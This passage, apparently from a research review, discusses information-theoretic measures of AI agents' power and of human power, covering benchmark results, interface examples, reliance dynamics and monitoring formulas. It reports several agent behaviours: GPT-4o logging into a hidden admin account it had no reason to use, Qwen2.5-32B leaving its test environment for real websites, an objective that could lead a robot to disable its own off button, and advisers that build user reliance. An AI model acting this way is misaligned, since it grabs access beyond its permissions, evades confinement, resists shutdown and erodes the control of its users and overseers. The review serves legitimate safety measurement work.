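The first tests of the method used text versions of two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and moving around a small grid, where empowerment could also be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct calculations was 0.80 to 0.94. When the agents were prevented from reasoning step by step before acting, their estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

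Four models, including GPT-4o and o3, were compared on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Newer models have since overtaken them. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on control over the site.

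In their most relevant test for power, they hid the username and password of an administrator's account on another page and gave the agents no reward for logging in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when an agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an approximation error.) This suggests that a developer could use such estimates to find moments when an agent gains access, without listing those moments in advance.

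Some high empowerment estimates came from behavior that did not help the models complete their tasks. In 40% of its runs on the Reddit-like site, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites such as the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In an airline customer service test, estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. In the shop version of the test, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, estimates fell as model size increased, because the smaller models invented invalid commands and the varied error messages they got back counted as influence.

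A more serious limitation for our purposes is that Song and colleagues measure the information that an agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows, without taking the maximum over policies. An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation therefore gets 0 bits there, whatever else it could have done. A guarantor that never departs from its policy would get 0 bits, as would a reviewer that approves everything. The estimates from logs leave out some of the unused power that the original definition includes.

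*Active Inference* (2026) usefully distinguishes between the control that the environment allows in principle, the control the agent believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. Removing step-by-step reasoning in the Tower of Hanoi worsened only the agent's use of the legal moves, which stayed the same. A developer who restricts an agent's permissions because logs gave a low estimate of its control may be surprised by what a better model does with the same permissions.

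### Useless options and longer horizons

Empowerment counts control even over things that don't matter. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an agent that can set m irrelevant switches gets m bits of empowerment for them.

This becomes a practical problem when an AI assistant tries to maximise a person's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two interfaces that an assistant could offer for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The other lets the person reach one of four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The assistant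 would choose the switches, even though the person could not then reach any of the goals.

A longer horizon makes this worse. Over ten steps, the useless board gives 30 bits of empowerment and the useful interface about 5.4. Anyone who reports empowerment therefore has to say how many steps it covers. POWER depends similarly on γ, since an agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from later options.

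Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless options. Rankings by empowerment and by human power still had an average correlation of only 0.58.

Human power has a different weakness. It depends on the list of goals, so an AI system that maximised it could gain by choosing a convenient list. But unlike empowerment, the measure allows for human error. If a person makes mistakes when faced with many options, an AI system that maximised human power would limit the options, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham also tested their objective in a small grid where a locked door blocked a human from a goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told the goal.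 They also expect some unwelcome behaviour, since the same objective could lead a robot to disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.

Time causes another difficulty for limits that a developer checks only once. Oberman models a user who follows an AI's advice in a fraction ε of cases. Each message can increase this reliance:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

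where η is how much the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 0.1, η is 0.1 and nothing fades, ε reaches 0.69 after ten messages. A check at launch would have found only 0.1. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an adviser that earns approval is never to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but to build it in sessions of sixteen. He recommends a cap on influence that the conversation itself cannot change, or regular resets of the adviser's memory.

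### Inputs and uses

The measures differ in what someone must know before using them:

| Measure | What it needs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | A record of what happened and a causal model | Inquiry after an incident |
| Ability-based responsibility | The agents' options, what they know and what follows from their choices | Finding who could prevent an outcome |
| Empowerment | Possible actions and a model of their consequences | Limiting what an agent can reach |
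| POWER | The same, plus a distribution of goals and a discount factor | Comparing situations in which an agent could pursue many goals |
| Human power | The same model, plus a list of goals and a model of how people behave | An objective or a limit for an AI system |
| Control incentives | A causal diagram that includes the agent's reward | Finding bad incentives at the design stage |

An inquiry couldn't use the direct measures to decide who contributed to a faulty release. Before the vote, each reviewer has 0.19 bits of power if the other two vote by coin toss. That figure is the same whether C then approves the faulty release or rejects it and the other two outvote C.

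Before deployment, a developer can calculate what an agent's permissions would let it do, but can calculate a causal score only for an invented incident. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest one possible limit, under which an AI system would pursue some other aim on condition that long-term human power never falls below its starting level. They warn that there may be no policy that meets this condition. The limit has to cover everyone affected because, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes, an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. A limit measured only in bits would also be crude, because one bit may decide the colour of a button or whether a hospital's network stays on.

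Records can still help with monitoring after deployment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use two figures from logs: how often users get what they were trying to get, P, and the average number K of the N possible goals that each interaction satisfies. From these they calculate a lower limit on how much an interaction reveals about what the user was pursuing:

P log₂(P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N)).

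This measure is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2 when there are four goals, each interaction satisfies one, and the success rate is 90%. If the figure falls over time, users may be losing control of the system. But a system that always gave users one of the three things they hadn't wanted would still score 0.42 bits, so anyone monitoring the figure also has to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on the figure, because rewarding the system for it would corrupt the measurement.
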